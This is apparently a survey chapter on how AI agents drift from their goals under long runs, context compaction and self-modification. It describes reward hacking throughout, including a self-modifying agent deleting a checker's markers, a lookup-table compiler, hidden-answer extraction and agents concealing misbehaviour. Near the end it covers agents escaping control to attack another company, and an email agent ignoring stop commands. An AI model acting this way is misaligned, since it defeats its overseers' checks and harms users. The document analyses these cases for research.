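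### Loops with an outside check

Running tests or verifying a proof gives the author information that doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. Even if a model is sure its sorting function is right, a test can show that the function returns an unsorted list. Essays have no comparable test, so a loop that edits them usually relies only on opinions.

A judge can sometimes check an answer independently by solving the problem itself first. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer while evaluating it, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only about 1 per cent, even though the answer under review was visible throughout. Committing to an answer first seems to have stopped the judge from adapting its solution to the one it was checking.

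Having a judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse because the judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which makes it hard to use for essays, since two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common.

Developers can also combine a judge with fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The model can learn to raise its score by adding self-praise to its predictions. A rule-based check on the fully determined parts of a response gives such praise no credit.

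An outside check has to be out of reach of the model whose work it checks. In the checklist task, a program calculated the reward, but it relied on a file that the model could edit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, some agents found and read the answer key. Across six test suites, the reported score for those runs was always 100 per cent, while honest runs scored between 35 and 89 per cent.

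## Do agents keep their goal when they run for long or modify themselves?

An AI agent that works for hours may stop following its instructions because it has forgotten them, lost some of the training that made it refuse harmful requests, or come to pursue a different goal. Any of these could lower its score on a safety test, but checking what restores the original behaviour can help tell them apart. If repeating the instructions is enough, the agent had probably forgotten them. If it misbehaves even in a fresh session with its original instructions, its weights have probably changed.

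Many agents keep the same weights, code and tools throughout a job, and only the text in front of them changes.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated stock market where a language model managed a fictional firm's portfolio. Its system prompt (the developers' standing instructions at the start of the context) gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent read an update and traded. Some stocks suited its goal, and others suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit.

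The researchers then put the agents under pressure. News articles described the fund struggling or its rivals doing well, and stakeholders and employees sent emails complaining about the fund's direction. Other messages contained distracting technical questions. Once an agent had strayed from its goal, it received favourable news about the new strategy. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

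The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If $\phi$ is the share of the available money that an agent invests in stocks that suit its goal, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}),$$

where the baseline is a run without pressure. An agent that invests 80 per cent of its money correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it scores 0.2.

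When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted their instructions. A human manager told to maximise profits might also buy greener stocks after enough investors had asked for them, without thinking she had abandoned her job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal under the simple prompt and also responded most to the stronger prompt, perhaps just because they were more sensitive to all their input.

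In a harder test, which used the stronger prompt throughout, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, although under the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few of the old ones. The other agents were also better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

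Arike and colleagues found little evidence that length alone caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, agents mostly drifted much less. In another test, they replaced everything the agent had done in that phase with random strings. The more of these strings an agent had seen, the more it drifted, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier actions. Self-imitation was also the most likely explanation for GPT-4o mini's escalating consumption in the *BioBlue* simulations.

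The evidence for copying is only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copied random strings would also fail to use its trading tools. The score would count this as drift, even though the agent had broken down and hadn't adopted another goal.

This is goal drift, the report's second kind of shift, because the agents' behaviour moved towards another goal while their instructions stayed the same. Arike and colleagues make no claim about what went on inside the models. When asked for its goal at the end, GPT-4o mini usually stated one that didn't match its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers may be a sign that its goal had really changed, but a model that copies its history might also describe that history when asked.

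Other researchers use the term "goal drift" more loosely. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, also apply it to a search agent that keeps looking up the same film after finding the actress it needed. The repeated searches waste effort, but the agent may still be trying to answer the original question.

### Inheriting another model's drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading task with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal. The prompt was more explicit than the one in the earlier study, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with it, so better prompting can't explain the whole difference.

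The researchers then had each of the other models continue, for ten steps, the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, generally moved further from it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All of these runs continued the same GPT-4o mini history, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

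A model therefore seems to resist pressure better when it is continuing from its own record of good behaviour. This matters for any system in which a cheap model starts a job and a stronger one takes over.

Part of the measured drift was again a failure to sell. Menon and colleagues scored the agent's whole position at each step:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{money in the right stocks} - \text{money in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

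Suppose an agent inherits a fund worth 100, all in the wrong stocks, and receives 5 in new money each quarter. If it invests the new money correctly for ten quarters but sells nothing, it ends with 50 in the right stocks and 100 in the wrong ones. This gives it a bad score, about 0.67, even though every purchase served the right goal. Several models behaved similarly after a 32-step phase in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so for that model at least, some of the apparent drift came from an ambiguous instruction.

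A model that gives the system prompt priority over later messages does not necessarily resist drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini resisted drift, and they followed the system prompt in every run when a user message contradicted it. But Qwen3-235B came next on that test and readily inherited drift.

In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This is almost the reverse of goal drift, because the agent sticks to its old goal after the operator changes it. This could make a long-running agent hard to correct.

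Low drift isn't always desirable either. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, but the agent was under pressure to put the sickest first. An agent that drifts here does what most people would want. The effect of inherited history varied a lot between the trading task and the emergency room, so neither gives a general rate of drift.

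### How a summary can drop the rules

The trading agents could see their goal throughout. In longer jobs, the record of the work eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The software around the model then usually has the model summarise the work so far, deletes the history, and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent loses any rule that appeared only in the deleted history if the summary omits it.

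An agent that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected to her email may have lost an instruction while it ran. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, it tried to delete emails despite instructions to seek approval and repeated commands to stop. Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and might have missed something. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored new commands to stop.

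Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

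The summary had kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 per cent) and 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8 per cent).

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Forgetting the rule seems to explain more than half of the problem, but the rest must have another cause. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary left out the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

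*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) offers a way to separate forgetting from a loss of safety training. Chen gave seven models a rule, compacted the history, and then made a request that the rule forbade. Some rules were arbitrary company policies, such as sending email only within the company, which a model could know only from its context. Others were norms that models usually learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

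With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, violations rose to 50 per cent for company policies but only 6 per cent for the trained norms. Compaction doesn't change the weights, so the models kept their safety training and mostly lost information. When they had never been told the rules, they also broke them 47 per cent of the time, because most of the requests were ordinary ones. Most of the violations after compaction therefore don't show that the models' goals had changed, since a model can break a rule simply because it doesn't know about it.

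Chen also had some models continue from summaries that others had written. The table gives the percentage of company policies broken.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke few rules when it worked from its own summaries, but about half of them when it worked from other models' summaries. Its good record came mainly from writing better summaries. But each combination of model and summaries was tested in only 15 episodes, and the summaries were unusually short. When Chen lowered the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

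*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier coding agents also leave rules out of their summaries. In the main test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, accessing the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. The first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the agents were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

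In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent about what to leave alone. A coding agent can often recover the requirements by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. This is a problem for an agent with an open-ended objective, because the summary is more likely to keep the instruction to improve something than the limits on how to do it.

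Losing a rule doesn't always cause an agent to break it, though. In the runs Salle and colleagues examined, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule may instead lead an agent to leave it out of the summary, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to write down the rule against it.

From the user's point of view, these compaction studies show goal drift, because she never withdrew her instruction. But the agent is often following the instructions it still has, so it can drift without preferring a new goal. Putting instructions in the system prompt protects against this if the software preserves that prompt during compaction. When Chen put the same policies there, compaction caused no additional violations.

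### Four ways for an agent to change itself

Some agents also rewrite parts of themselves as they learn from their work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied the harm that can result when an agent changes its model, memory, tools or workflow, which they call "misevolution". Unlike the rational agents in the theory of self-modification, these agents don't check each change against their current goal.

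Some systems generate their own exercises and train their weights on the results. Researchers compared such models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after self-training, and all became less safe. The decline was gradual in two models that they tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training. An agent that operated a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but stopped doing so after training itself.

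The computer-using agent is the clearest case of lost safety training, because its weights had changed and it no longer behaved as before. Several of the other models started as "base" models, which developers normally haven't trained to refuse harmful requests, so their decline must have another explanation, such as a greater willingness or ability to complete any task.

**Memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved summaries of strategies from its earlier work. With these summaries in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4 per cent without them. The weights were the same, so the memory overrode the safety training without removing it, and deleting the memory should restore the refusals.

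Memory can also lead to reward hacking. Shao and colleagues gave agents a new request along with records of their past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models repeated what had received good feedback in ways that harmed users or the business. For example, a customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. This is the report's first kind of shift, in which behaviour departs from the true objective while the proxy, here customer feedback, stays fixed. The researchers wrote the 40 test cases by hand to put feedback in conflict with the true objective, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

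Agents that wrote tools and reused them on later tasks introduced possible security vulnerabilities in more than 76 per cent of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. Both results show poor security practice, but neither is evidence that an agent's goal had changed. An agent that has always been careless about security can do more damage once it saves and reuses its work.

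**Workflow.** Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise the steps models take on a task and uses the results to guide the search. They found that this too could make a system less safe. If the search measures only task performance, a safety check that takes time can be removed without penalty. This would be another case of the first kind of shift, and it could happen without any change to the models in the workflow.

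### Did self-modification cause the failure?

Language models often behave differently when they repeat the same task, so an agent that has modified itself can fail a safety test for reasons unrelated to the modification. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent in *SEABench* with one that did not modify itself.

Their benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The agent first works on tasks where it receives feedback and may edit its instruction files, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off self-modification and give this agent and the fixed agent the same safety tests. They attribute a failure to self-modification only if the fixed agent behaves safely and a judge model can trace the failure to an earlier update. One agent, for example, had written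 a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked.

On the selected tests, the self-modifying agents failed 316 times out of 720, and the fixed agents never failed. The fixed agents' perfect record is largely a result of how the tests were selected. The researchers started with tests that the fixed agent had passed, then revised them to look for cases where only the self-modifying agent failed.

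A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests they tried. Their totals imply the following results for 3,435 paired attempts:

| | Fixed agent failed | Fixed agent was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Self-modifying agent was safe | 242 | 2,088 |

The self-modifying agents failed 32 per cent of the time and the fixed ones 24 per cent. In 756 cases only one of the two agents failed, and in 514 of these it was the self-modifying one. If self-modification made no difference, the split should be about equal, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. But in the other 242 cases only the fixed agent failed, so a single failure by a self-modifying agent is little evidence that self-modification was the cause.

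The search looked for tests that would separate the two agents, so even the 8-point difference isn't a natural failure rate. The comparison also covers the whole history of changes, so it can't show whether a particular tool caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to compare two agents that differ only in that tool, which Das and colleagues leave to future work.

The failures mostly fit the first kind of shift. Agents could see feedback on task completion but not their safety scores, so the proxy left out safety. On the selected tests, self-modification raised task completion from 36 to 47 per cent. A rule that helped with one task, such as always including complete information, could lead an agent to reveal private details in another. The weights didn't change, so the agents hadn't lost their safety training, but some had written themselves broader instructions that competed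 with it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In these experiments, agents changed themselves as a result of ordinary work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), instead makes self-improvement the task. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces them with testing.

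The system starts with a coding agent built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. It repeatedly picks an agent from an archive and has that agent modify its own code, such as its tools for editing files. It tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works well enough to continue. Because the archive also keeps agents that aren't the current best, a change that brings no immediate gain can still lead to a better design later. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

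The best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software issues, compared with 20 per cent for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores are old by the standards of current coding agents, but the gains came from changing the software around the model without retraining it.

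In a separate experiment, the developers used the system to make agents less likely to claim falsely that they had run a tool, such as a set of tests. The checking program relied on markers that the agent's software recorded when the agent used a tool. One modified agent raised its score without solving the problem. It removed the markers, so the checker could no longer detect false claims.

This is reward hacking, and it comes close to changing the objective. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the agent had altered the evidence the rule relied on. Still, this reward hacking isn't good evidence that the agent's goal had changed. The system tries many modifications and keeps promising ones, so a change that disabled the checker would have survived whether it was deliberate or accidental.

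Keeping the outer procedure fixed therefore didn't protect the check, because the check depended on code the agent could edit. Later systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that generates improvements, which gives developers more to protect.

### Does self-improvement level off?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how long gains like these can continue. Suppose that a score $V$ can't exceed 1, and that round $t$ of revision raises its expected value by at least $\eta_t$. If the first draft is $z_0$, the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

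$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V(z_0).$$

So the gains must eventually shrink towards zero, for the same reason that the Two-Gate rule for self-modifying learners can accept only a limited number of changes.

They call their main result a "stationarity dichotomy". If the score has a fixed ceiling, improvement must level off. If the range of changes the agent can make keeps growing enough to sustain some minimum gain in every round, the score will eventually exceed any given value. The second case can apply only to measures without a maximum, which rules out a test that ends at 100 per cent.

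An agent might improve its scaffold (the tools, tests and prompts around the model) without changing the model's weights. For example, it might write a script that lets it test changes it couldn't test before, and so make new improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a model with fixed weights still has a ceiling, but they point out that progress towards it could speed up whenever the scaffold improves. They therefore recommend that auditors track changes to the scaffold as well as retraining.

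Their data show improvement levelling off but don't identify the cause. When an agent revised its solutions to 55 software issues over four rounds, the gains shrank towards zero, but the remaining problems were also fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next, but it also fell in programmers' sessions that predated AI tools.

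The theorem is much less reassuring about open-ended objectives. If a score has no maximum, an observer can't tell from shrinking gains whether the total has a limit. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2, but gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on eventually exceed any total, even though both sequences shrink towards zero.

The answer can also depend on how someone writes down the measure. Suppose an agent halves a program's running time in every round.

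| Round | Running time (seconds) | Seconds saved | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 1× |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2× |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 4× |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8× |

The agent's progress is slowing if we measure it in seconds saved, because it can never save more than 100 seconds, but accelerating if we measure it in speed. Both descriptions are correct until the agent reaches the machine's limit.

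The theorem describes how far a score can rise, but it doesn't cover any of the three kinds of shift. An agent could reach the same maximum score by solving the problems or by disabling the checker, and it could keep changing its instructions after the score levelled off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time. If researchers also gave each version the same safety tests, they could find out whether behaviour keeps shifting after the measured gains stop.

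## What has continued optimisation done in deployed systems and frontier models?

Companies were using machine learning to pursue open-ended objectives well before coding agents began rewriting their own tools. These companies' systems affect far more people than laboratory experiments but are harder to learn from. A researcher with a simulator can compute the true objective and compare it with the proxy, but there is no agreed measure of whether a social network's users are better off.

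### Ranking posts by engagement

Social networks rank posts for engagement, which is an open-ended objective. A ranking program predicts how likely a user is to click on, comment on or share each post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted likelihood at the top.

Facebook is a useful case because it changed its measure publicly and some of its internal research later leaked. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In practice, the program gave points for comments, reshares and reactions. This measure was probably closer to what users wanted than time spent was, but people also write many comments when they argue.

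Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and some European political parties had told the company that they were posting more negative material because of it, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. The Washington Post reported that an angry-face reaction had once counted five times as much as a like. Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before, so the extra weight seems to have done harm without raising engagement.

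Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment with Meta, Facebook's parent company. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the experiment, so its ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

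The experiment also couldn't test the political parties' complaint, because changing one user's feed doesn't change what other people post. If ranking does harm mainly by changing what people choose to write, an experiment on individual feeds will miss most of that harm. The experiment didn't compare the 2018 formula with the previous one either, so it is still unclear how much that change contributed to political hostility.

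### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with user reactions to GPT-4o. On 25 April, it finished rolling out an update that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

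An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs have weight $w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.8w > 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds 0.25. At a weight of 0.2, training favours honesty, and at 0.3 it favours flattery, even though the older signals still count for more than twice as much as the thumbs.

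OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was also a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

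In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, because some people enjoy flattery at first and regret relying on it later. But it takes longer to measure, and a user could remain satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

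This was an objective change, since OpenAI altered the mix of signals used to score the model's answers. The episode shows that such a change can pass a major company's tests and reach the public. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment.

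### Making a script faster by skipping the work

Frontier models also exploit the way they are scored when they have no users to please. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, published 10,919 records of agents at work, including 103 in which a model hacked its reward without being prompted to misbehave. In one, an agent that had to make a training script run faster created a link to the finished reference model and presented that as the model it had trained.

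The task comes from RE-Bench, METR's suite of research-engineering problems, which scores an agent by how much it improves a result. *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, reports that METR had found unusually high rates of reward hacking on the suite, particularly with OpenAI's o3, and rates of almost 100 per cent on the script task. In the replication, o3 attempted that task ten times, and a judge model found hacking in all ten attempts.

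The scoring may explain part of the incentive to cheat. The score is the logarithm of the running time, and lower is better. Suppose the script initially takes 250 seconds. An agent that honestly halves this lowers the score by $\log 2$, or about 0.7. An agent that copies the finished weights in one second lowers it by $\log 250$, or about 5.5, which is eight times as much. If the task were to halve the running time, both agents would pass, so cheating might still be less work but wouldn't earn a better score.

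This suggests that models should cheat more on open-ended tasks than on tasks they simply complete. METR also has a suite of tasks to complete, HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks with a definite requirement. But *EvilGenie* (2025) quotes only a combined figure for GPT-5 on RE-Bench and HCAST, which can't be used to compare the two. METR found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs, or 2.3 per cent. If 89 of those runs had been on RE-Bench and all the hacks had occurred there, the rate would have been 20 per cent on the open-ended tasks and zero on the others. The combined figure would be the same if the rate had been 2.3 per cent on both suites.

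*EvilGenie* measured a rate of 0.7 per cent for GPT-5 on programming problems with unambiguous requirements. That is lower than METR's figure, which the paper suggests may be because METR's tasks and environment were more complex.

Separate rates for the two suites wouldn't settle the question either, because models could see the scoring code in the open-ended group. In the script task, the scoring program is in a file on the agent's machine, and the agent can run it without limit. An agent that can read the scorer can discover that copying the weights will work. So a higher rate on RE-Bench could come from the open-ended score, the visible code, or both.

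Running the script task in four versions could separate these causes. Half of the agents would have to make the script as fast as possible, and the rest would only have to halve its running time. In each group, only some agents could read the scorer's code. If hiding that code removed most of the cheating in both groups, the open-ended score would matter less than it seems.

The wording of the task would also have to stay the same, because small changes can have a large effect. In the replication, telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did presenting the job as a colleague's request. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking from ten runs in ten to three. Ten runs of one model are a small sample, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation,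 similarly regards METR's figures as specific to the tasks and the surrounding software. According to the survey, the figures can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training or prompts.

Detection adds another source of error. According to *EvilGenie*, METR's monitoring of GPT-5 missed 16.7 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. With 18 hacks in 789 runs, a monitor like that would catch 15 and raise about 35 false alarms. Counting all its alarms as hacks would therefore give nearly three times the true rate.

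METR found the 103 cases of reward hacking in its collection by searching for suspicious scores and keywords, and warns that their frequency is weak evidence of how often models behave this way. The cases are better evidence that reward hacking happens without anyone asking for it, and of the forms it takes.

### Does more optimisation make the problem worse?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how the gap between a proxy and real success changes as a coding agent keeps working. In one experiment, agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself. The true objective was to make training a complete AI model faster, and the researchers measured whether each program did this too.

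The share of tasks with a gain on the visible score exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The researchers think that agents find most of the legitimate improvements early and then increasingly exploit the visible score.

That may be right, but the experiment counts any gain on the speed test as reward hacking if it doesn't show up in total training time. Suppose a program accounts for 2 per cent of the time needed to train a model. An agent that legitimately doubles the program's speed saves 1 per cent of the total, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The experiment would then record a hack even though the agent had done what it was told. Other gains were less legitimate. For example, an agent could switch off calculations that training needs but the speed test doesn't check.

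The gap can widen without earlier real gains disappearing. As agents keep trying, they raise the visible score on more tasks, and each of these adds to the gap unless there is a real gain as well. The widening gap is therefore good evidence that further increases in the visible score reflect less and less real improvement, but weaker evidence that the agents became more inclined to cheat.

The main experiment used 30 larger programming tasks with a definite end, since an agent can't do better than pass every visible test. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. In one run, Codex was building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It first produced a genuine one:

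| Version | Lines of code | Visible tests passed (per cent) | Hidden tests passed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53 | 43 |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97 | 0 |

The lookup table matched the test programs to answers that the agent had computed in advance with an existing compiler. The search program wrapped around the agent selected this version because it had the higher visible score. More optimisation turned a partly working compiler into one that couldn't compile anything new.

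This happened even though the objective had an upper limit, so severe over-optimisation doesn't require an open-ended score. The genuine compiler was still far from that limit, and the agent had found an easier way to reach it.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include such cases in their measure of reward hacking, though they acknowledge that this agent wasn't hacking on purpose. A human programmer who tested every feature separately might have made the same mistake.

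They found something similar in a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a well-known test suite that contains only valid programs, so the feedback didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

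Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and in several settings they widened it. The gap also tended to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Unlike the larger networks in the traffic simulator, stronger models had smaller gaps, presumably because they are more likely to write features that work together.

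### When cheating obscures what a model can do

By June 2026, reward hacking was common enough to interfere with measuring a frontier model's abilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

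The estimate depends on what happens to the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | None given |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose the model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the researchers exclude those runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore too long for the model under the first rule but within its reach under the other two.

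METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible way to score work, since the user didn't get what she asked for, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Excluding runs with cheating, which seems more neutral, removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

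Because of the cheating, people lost information they need when deciding whether a model is safe to release. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, as can the model's own tendencies. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate of cheating than earlier models therefore doesn't show that longer or more intensive training made it more inclined to cheat.

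METR found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches this behaviour, it would probably catch more serious misalignment too. But METR would worry if a future model showed far less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The concern seems reasonable, since OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

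Reward hacking can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped its control during testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so the incident can't show whether they would have done the same if they could have succeeded honestly.

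## How can the pressure of optimisation be limited?

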